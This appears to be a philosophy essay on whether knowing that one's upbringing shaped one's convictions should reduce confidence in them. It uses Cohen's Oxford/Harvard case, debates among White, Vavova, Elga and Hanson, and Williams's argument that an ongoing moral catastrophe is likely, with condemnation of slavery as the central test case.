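In 1961 Cohen had to choose between Harvard and Oxford for graduate study. Some of his teachers in Montreal favoured Harvard, where the leading philosopher was W. V. O. Quine. Cohen went to Oxford because moving to Europe seemed more exciting than moving to Massachusetts. In his lecture *Paradoxes of Conviction*, published in 2000, he recalls learning there to ask of any claim whether it was analytic (true just because of what its words mean, like "all bachelors are unmarried") or synthetic (true for some more substantial reason). In his second year he read an article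 in which Quine argued that no truths are analytic. Cohen didn't want to believe this, but he didn't want to reject it for that reason. He worked through Quine's arguments and other philosophers' replies, and decided that Quine's arguments were bad.

Most philosophers of Cohen's generation who had studied at Harvard thought Quine was right, and Cohen couldn't believe this was a coincidence. Students at each university had heard one set of reasons from people they knew and admired, and had found those reasons more persuasive. So in some sense he believed in the distinction because he had gone to Oxford, which is no reason to think the distinction is sound.

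Mill had made a similar observation about religion in *On Liberty*. He thought that people who distrust their own judgement tend to rely on "the world", by which they mean their own party, sect, church or class. It doesn't trouble them that accident decided which world they rely on, or that the causes that made a man an Anglican in London would have made him a Buddhist or a Confucian in Peking.

Mill's Anglican may be much like Nora, but Cohen was not. He could explain the distinction, apply it to sentences nobody had classified for him and answer objections to it, yet he would probably have rejected it if he had gone to Harvard. The definition of robustness holds a person's abilities fixed and removes part of her background knowledge, but an education changes both. Oxford gave Cohen arguments and may have trained his sense of which arguments were good. A conviction can therefore pass most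 of our tests for a principled commitment and still depend on where its holder studied.

Cohen had the same worry about his moral and political views. He grew up in a communist family in a working-class Jewish part of Montreal and became an uncompromising egalitarian. He imagines meeting a long-lost identical twin who was raised in a politically moderate home and is comfortable with limited inequality. Cohen admits this would shake his confidence, even if the twin had no new arguments. He also thinks an imaginary twin should trouble him as much as a real one. If so, Tomas should be troubled by an imaginary twin who grew up in Charleston.

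### From another childhood to less confidence

Applied to slavery, the argument from upbringing goes like this:

1. If I had grown up in a slaveholding family in Charleston, I would have believed that slavery was acceptable.
2. Where I grew up has no bearing on whether slavery is acceptable.
3. I can't justifiably think that my grounds for condemning slavery are better than a Charlestonian's grounds for accepting it.
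4. If I can't justifiably think that my grounds are better than someone else's grounds for a rival belief, I lack good reason to prefer my own belief.
5. So I should be less confident that slavery was wrong.

Cohen's own version rests on the third and fourth steps and has a harsher conclusion, that keeping such beliefs is irrational. He wasn't sure that the argument was sound. He was puzzled because its premises looked hard to fault, yet we don't usually think people irrational for keeping the convictions they grew up with.

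The first premise is probably true of most people, but not of everyone, since some people who grew up among slaveholders came to condemn slavery. It also assumes that the Charlestonian would still be me. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Dealing with Moral Multiplicity* (2013) points out that without any genes or personal experiences "there would be no 'you' at all". Cohen would clearly have been the same man if he had studied at Harvard. It is less clear that Tomas could have been born in 1810, but this hardly settles the matter, because he can ask whether his education misled him without imagining that he had a different one.

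The second premise is true of the mere fact that someone grew up in a particular place, but false of much that comes with growing up there. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, gives the example of believing that Tom's new baby is a boy because you remember that the baby is named Owen. The memory both helps cause the belief and is a good reason for it. Similarly, a girl who grows up in a town where former slaves tell their stories has come across evidence because of where she lives. Silva (2016) adds that learning where a belief came from can even strengthen it, for instance if you learn that the fact you believe in caused your belief.

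In the case of slavery, the third premise is the one to challenge. Cohen, like Williamson, makes an exception for the belief that the earth is round, because the evidence for it is overwhelming. Catholics and Presbyterians, by contrast, would often admit that the other side's grounds are no worse than their own. *Meta-Coherence vs. Humble Convictions* (2008), a post on the blog *Philosophy, et cetera*, states the same condition explicitly: if you think the Harvard reasons are, impartially considered, just as weighty, your belief in the Oxford view should be undermined immediately.

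Cohen considers resisting the third premise with what he calls the depth solution. People who grow up with a view usually hear a more sophisticated case for it than outsiders do, so they can fairly dismiss many attacks on it as superficial. This explains how intelligent people come to disagree, but it doesn't help any of them to stay confident, because each should expect the other side to have heard a deeper case for its own view too. Anyone who knows the defence of slavery only from a school textbook is in this position, since the planters' ministers and professors surely had more to say for it.

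Even so, the planters' case depended partly on factual claims that people could check, such as that slaves were content and that freed people would starve. Someone who has looked at the evidence against those claims can justifiably think the planters' grounds were worse, by the standards of evidence the planters used in other matters. So the third premise is probably false of Tomas if he has looked at that evidence. It may be true of Nora, who doesn't know what the planters' grounds were, unless she takes a historian's word that they were bad.

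Philosophers have attacked the fourth premise too. Boot, in *Paradoxes of Conviction*, an essay with the same title as Cohen's, argues that the whole argument is fallacious. A reviewer of Cohen's book in New Left Review finds the charge of irrationality strained, since few people would call their beliefs irrational just because a case they haven't heard might be equally strong. That objection is fair when we have no idea whether such a case exists, but Cohen had good reason to think that one existed at Harvard and that able people accepted it.

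Brian Barry offered Cohen a more ordinary counterexample. Two people see the same play and agree about its merits and faults, but one likes it more because the merits impress her more. Neither seems irrational. Cohen replies that whether they are depends on how they explain the difference. If each thinks her own taste is better, she can comfortably keep her view. If both attribute the difference to their backgrounds, he finds it odd that they go on disagreeing.

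Some philosophers would defend both theatregoers by appealing to permissivism, the view that one body of evidence can support more than one rational opinion. For example, jurors can reasonably disagree about a difficult case. Katia Vavova (2016) answers in *Irrelevant Influences* that even a permissivist has to meet her own standards, and that learning about her upbringing may give her reason to think she hasn't. A juror who values consistency should still worry if she learns that she excuses defendants from her own town for things she condemns in others.

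### What the twin is evidence of

White doubts that the accident of our upbringing is a separate reason to question our beliefs. He thinks it can weaken a belief only by indicating another problem that would weaken it anyway, such as unreliable thinking or disagreement with people as well placed to judge as we are. On this view, Cohen's problem is simply that clever philosophers at Harvard disagreed with him.

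White tests this by supposing that Harvard had no graduate students, but that any it did have would have rejected the distinction. Then there are no Harvard graduate students to disagree with Cohen, but he should still worry. White's explanation is that the imaginary students would have heard an impressive case from real professors, or would have come under their professors' influence, and the same may be true of students at Oxford. He thinks this makes the problem one of disagreement again.

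Vavova replies that disagreement may accompany the problem without causing it. If a dictator brainwashed everyone into holding the same belief, nobody would disagree, but anyone who found out would have reason to doubt the belief. In her view, disagreement and suspicious influences are two kinds of evidence that we have made a mistake.

This seems the better account, and the difference matters in the case of slavery. If the only trouble were disagreement among living people, Nora would have nothing to worry about, because hardly anyone now defends slavery. But if nearly everyone took that answer from the same sort of schooling, their agreement should not reassure her, and she needs to know whether the schooling was a good guide.

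Vavova uses an imaginary experiment to show when we should doubt what guides our beliefs. You watch a short video and then read data on whether pets help chronically ill elderly people. The data convince you, and you buy your grandmother a puppy. Then the experimenters write to say the video contained hidden images that led half of the participants to misread the data. They can't tell you which half you were in.

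You can't dismiss this by reasoning that pets do help, that you believe they do, and that you were therefore in the lucky half, because that relies on the very judgement the letter gives you reason to doubt. The experimenter has also read the data, but she needn't worry, because it is merely possible that somebody has tampered with her thinking, whereas the probability that you are wrong is about one half.

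Vavova concludes from this that, to the extent that you have good independent reason to think you are mistaken about something, you must revise your confidence in it accordingly, as far as you can. This is the Good Independent Reason Principle. A reason is independent if it doesn't rely on the belief in question or on the arguments and evidence for it.

Cohen's case seems to meet this condition. Apart from his views on Quine, he thought Harvard and Oxford were equally good places to learn philosophy. Yet their students reliably came away with opposite beliefs, so at least one of the two was misleading its students, and it could well have been his. He would have escaped the problem if he had known, for example, that Quine was a spellbinding teacher and Ayer a dull one. Harvard students would then have been more likely to follow their teacher for the wrong reasons, and Cohen could have known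 this without first deciding who was right.

### Lucky to be rational

Elga (2008), in *Lucky to be rational*, thinks that whether Cohen should lose confidence depends on how the universities influenced their students. Suppose Harvard and Oxford teach the same standards of reasoning, but students at both make too many allowances for the local experts. Cohen should then be less confident, because he has probably violated his own standards. Elga compares him to a pilot who calculates that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii, then notices that she is flying high enough to risk hypoxia, a lack of oxygen that impairs judgement without warning. She should doubt her calculations even if they are correct.

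Suppose instead that each university teaches its own fundamental standards and that its students apply them perfectly. Elga argues that Cohen then has no special reason to lose confidence. Nobody has an independent reason to trust their most basic standards. So if Cohen objects that at least one university's standards must be wrong and that he has no independent reason to think his are right, he is only raising the old sceptical worry that we could all be coherent and mistaken. That worry is more vivid when a coin toss or a choice of university determines someone's standards, but it is no stronger.

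Elga supports this with a story about twins, Jill and Jack. Their parents tossed a coin to decide which baby would get a treatment that makes arguments for God's existence seem more persuasive and which would get one with the opposite effect. Jill sees a film of the toss and can't reasonably deny that it influenced what she now thinks. Whatever opinion she ends up with will still come partly from the toss. If it were never reasonable to stand by such an opinion, no reasonable person could ever learn that her way of judging came from chance, which Elga finds absurd. He concludes that a person may sometimes say she was lucky to be rational.

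This is less convincing than the hypoxia example. Jill and Jack could each move towards agnosticism, and the toss would then explain much less of what they believe. Elga stipulates that the treatments influence their final opinions even when they know about the treatments, but this doesn't show that each of them is reasonable to hold the resulting opinion.

Elga's view would generally let both Tomas and a perfectly consistent slaveholder keep their convictions after learning that each would have believed the opposite if raised in the other's home. The slaveholder may still be unjustified, since Elga allows that coherent beliefs can be unjustified for some other reason, which could be the evidence that Harman thinks everyone has. But the slaveholder wouldn't learn of his mistake from the history of his opinions.

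### How much to set aside

Most of this dispute depends on what "independent" means. White and Elga are wary of demanding independent reason to think we are *reliable*, because we would have to set aside so much to meet that demand that we would become sceptics about everything. Vavova agrees that it is too strong. Her weaker demand lets us keep our beliefs unless we have independent reason to think we are *unreliable*.

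We still have to decide what counts as independent. Suppose Tomas sets aside only his belief that slavery is wrong and his arguments for it. He can then compare his schooling with a planter's son's without assuming that either of them is right. The planter's son learned about slavery from people who made their living from it, in a town that punished dissent, and he seldom heard a slave speak freely. These are bad conditions for finding out whether slavery is wrong, whatever the answer is. We wouldn't let a man judge a lawsuit over his own property. Tomas's teachers had much less to gain from their answer, so he has independent reason to trust his schooling more on this question.

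Suppose a critic makes him set aside everything moral that he learned as a child, on the ground that it all came from the same source. He loses the belief that what the enslaved woman wants matters, and with it most of his means of judging whether a moral education is any good. He can no longer compare the two schools because he has nothing left to compare them with, which doesn't show that they are equally good.

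Vavova accepts a similar result. She imagines that all of Cohen's beliefs rest on the analytic/synthetic distinction like an upside-down pyramid. He can't evaluate the distinction independently, so her principle doesn't require him to revise it. This avoids scepticism, but it has an awkward consequence for morality. A slaveholder who had built his whole outlook on racial hierarchy would be safer from the argument than one who held the same belief as an isolated prejudice, which is the opposite of what we would expect. In practice, few people's beliefs all rest on a single one, and a slaveholder who also believes that judges shouldn't profit from their verdicts can use that belief to start evaluating racial hierarchy.

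### A pill and a teacher

Imagine that Nora has never thought about debt bondage and thinks the brickworks is as likely to be wronging its labourers as treating them fairly. Then either a pill or a teacher causes her to believe that it is wronging them. She would not have believed this without the pill or the teacher.

A coin toss decides which of the pill's two versions she swallows. One makes the arguments against the brickworks seem convincing, and the other makes the arguments for it seem convincing. As with the answers of George's students, her being convinced that the brickworks is wronging its labourers is evidence only if it is more likely when the brickworks is wronging them than when it isn't. The coin toss doesn't depend on how the labourers are treated, so her conviction is equally likely either way. Her feeling that the arguments are good isn't evidence either, because the pill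 would have produced it whether or not they were. Once she learns about the pill, she should go back to 50 per cent until she can check the arguments in a way the pill doesn't affect.

The teacher shows Nora how to read the labourers' contracts, sends her to talk to the labourers when the owner isn't there, and makes her answer the owner's best defence. Suppose that pupils taught this way condemn nine in ten of the practices that are wrong and only one in ten of those that aren't. If the odds that a practice is wrong start out even, Bayes's theorem puts them at 9 to 1 once Nora condemns it. She should then be 90 per cent confident that it is wrong, and learning about the teacher gives her no reason to be less confident.

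The difference isn't that one cause is chemical. A tablet that relieved a tired juror's headache might improve her verdict, and a teacher who made pupils chant the answer would be as bad as the pill. What matters is whether the cause would have tended to produce a different belief if the moral truth had been different. (If slavery is wrong in every possible world, as many philosophers think, we can ask instead how the same method does on other moral questions.)

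The figures for the teacher are invented, and Nora would need a way to estimate real ones. If her only evidence that he is good is that his pupils condemn the brickworks, she is reasoning like the participant who trusted the data on pets on the grounds that pets help. She could look at how well his pupils judge other cases, or at whether he lets them reach conclusions he dislikes.

Most people's schooling about slavery was probably a mixture of both. Nora's teachers gave her the accepted answer, and teachers in Charleston did the same for their pupils. If we look only at the classroom, this method resembles the pill, except that place of birth decides the content instead of a coin. But today's answer may have become accepted partly because people heard the testimony of slaves, compared arguments and saw the predictions about emancipation fail. If so, Nora's conviction is memorised but not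 arbitrary, because she has inherited the results of something more like the good teacher's method.

### Counting the neighbours

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that people treat their inherited morality rationally. In his blog post *Choose*, he observes that children copy the morality around them and then treat it as true for everyone in all times and places. When they later learn that other cultures disagree, they rarely return to neutral uncertainty.

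A perfect Bayesian would not give the early lessons this advantage. She multiplies her odds by one number for each piece of evidence, and the product is the same in any order. She should therefore reach the same conclusions whether she experiences her own culture before or after learning about the others. Hanson concludes that we must limit our moral claims to our own culture, admit that we didn't form them as Bayesians, become much less certain, or explain why we are an exception.

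A child will become far too confident if she treats her neighbours as separate witnesses when they all copied their opinion from one ancestor. Suppose she starts at even odds that a practice is wrong, and that hearing one well-informed adult condemn it should double those odds. Ten adults who had each investigated the matter separately would raise the odds to 1,024 to 1, but ten who had copied one ancestor would raise them only to 2 to 1. Ten foreigners who copied the opposite view from an ancestor of their own should then bring her back to even odds, but they will hardly affect her if she has already reached 1,024 to 1.

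That is a plausible account of much moral confidence, but stubbornness alone doesn't prove Hanson's claim. A Bayesian who has seen the sun rise ten thousand times should also be slow to change their mind about it. Reading a chapter about a foreign culture also provides less evidence than growing up in it, so the two sets of evidence need not balance. The trolley experiments support him more directly, since the order of two examples influenced even philosophers who had seen both.

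Hanson also argues that moral change would look roughly like a random walk if it were rational updating, and that it usually doesn't. His reason is presumably that a Bayesian who expects to be more confident tomorrow should already be more confident today. But a single belief can keep gaining support for a long time because new evidence keeps favouring it. The pattern is evidence against people's rationality only if moral opinions in general drift in directions that their holders could have predicted.

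One of his readers replied that ancient cultures disagreed about science too, and that no well-informed person is therefore neutral between modern and Aztec astronomy. The reader is right that disagreement alone doesn't require neutrality. The comparison works best where a culture's moral view depended on testable claims, as the defence of slavery partly did, and less well where both sides accept the same facts.

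Another reader suggested that morals are more like goals than beliefs, so Bayes's theorem doesn't apply to them. The Center on Long-Term Risk's essay similarly says that it is up to us whether to adjust our values when we learn that we could have had others. Someone who thinks this can reject the second premise of the argument from upbringing because, on this view, there is no moral truth for an upbringing to bear on. But then she can't claim that the slaveholder was mistaken, only that she opposes what he did.

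### Fifteen confident beliefs

If upbringing can mislead whole societies, it may be misleading ours. Evan Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, argues that it probably is. By a moral catastrophe he means serious, large-scale wrongdoing for which many members of a society share responsibility. Slavery and the Holocaust are his main examples.

His first argument is inductive. Nearly every past society we know of committed some great wrong, and many of the people responsible sincerely thought they were acting well. The Romans kept slaves and crucified people, but were proud of having abolished human sacrifice. Like them, we can see the moral progress we have made but not how much remains, so we should expect to have blind spots of our own. Mill had made much the same point with Marcus Aurelius, a conscientious and humane emperor who nonetheless persecuted the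 Christians.

Williams's second argument does not rely on history. He lists many ways in which a society could be badly wrong, for example about animals, abortion, prisons or distant poverty. Suppose we are 95 per cent confident on each of 15 such questions that we are not making a catastrophic mistake. If the questions are independent, the chance that we are avoiding such a mistake on all of them is 0.95 to the power of 15, or about 46 per cent, so we are more likely than not to be making at least one.

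The figure depends heavily on how the possible mistakes are related.

| Relation between the 15 possible mistakes | Chance of making none |
|---|---|
| At most one of them can be real | 25% |
| Independent | 46% |
| All real or none | 95% |

Williams notes that some of the possible mistakes exclude each other, since we can't be punishing the same criminals both too harshly and too leniently, so he regards 46 per cent as too optimistic. Cohen's example suggests a reason to raise the figure. If one upbringing gave us all 15 opinions, a fault in it would probably affect several at once. That makes the chance that we have made no mistakes higher than 46 per cent, but it also means that if we are wrong about one question, we are probably wrong about others. The expected number of mistakes is 0.75 in every row.

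Critics can reply to the inductive argument that we are better than past societies at finding our errors. We let many people speak whom earlier societies silenced, and Mill thought that only open discussion entitled anyone to confidence. Williams admits that some generation may eventually get everything right, but thinks it naive to assume that ours has, since our parents or grandparents took racial segregation for granted. Open discussion also helps only those who can take part, which leaves out animals and people not yet born.

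A reader commenting on *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, a blog post about Williams's paper, objects that people in a century may well condemn us, but their view will be just one more point of view. Williams assumes that there are moral facts, so he and this reader disagree about whether such facts exist, which is a more basic question than whether the induction works.

Williams's argument also limits how far anyone can push the argument from upbringing. We count slavery among past catastrophes because we trust our judgement that it was one. If learning about our upbringing destroyed that trust, we would have no list of past catastrophes from which to predict a present one. Williams therefore gives us reason to expect a mistake somewhere, but not to doubt everything we learned as children. The mistake is more likely to be in practices we profit from and seldom discuss than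 in our condemnation of slavery, which has survived a long and bitter dispute.

In *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, Yarandi (2023) describes "gray cases", in which learning about an influence on a belief should worry us but doesn't justify giving the belief up. He argues that such cases give us reason to look into the matter further. Williams similarly recommends that whole societies try to find their errors faster and avoid making policies that are hard to undo. In 1861, hoping to prevent a civil war, the US Congress passed a constitutional amendment that would have barred the federal government from ever abolishing slavery, though the states did not ratify it. Williams thinks that even members who saw nothing wrong with slavery should have voted against the amendment, because they might have been mistaken.
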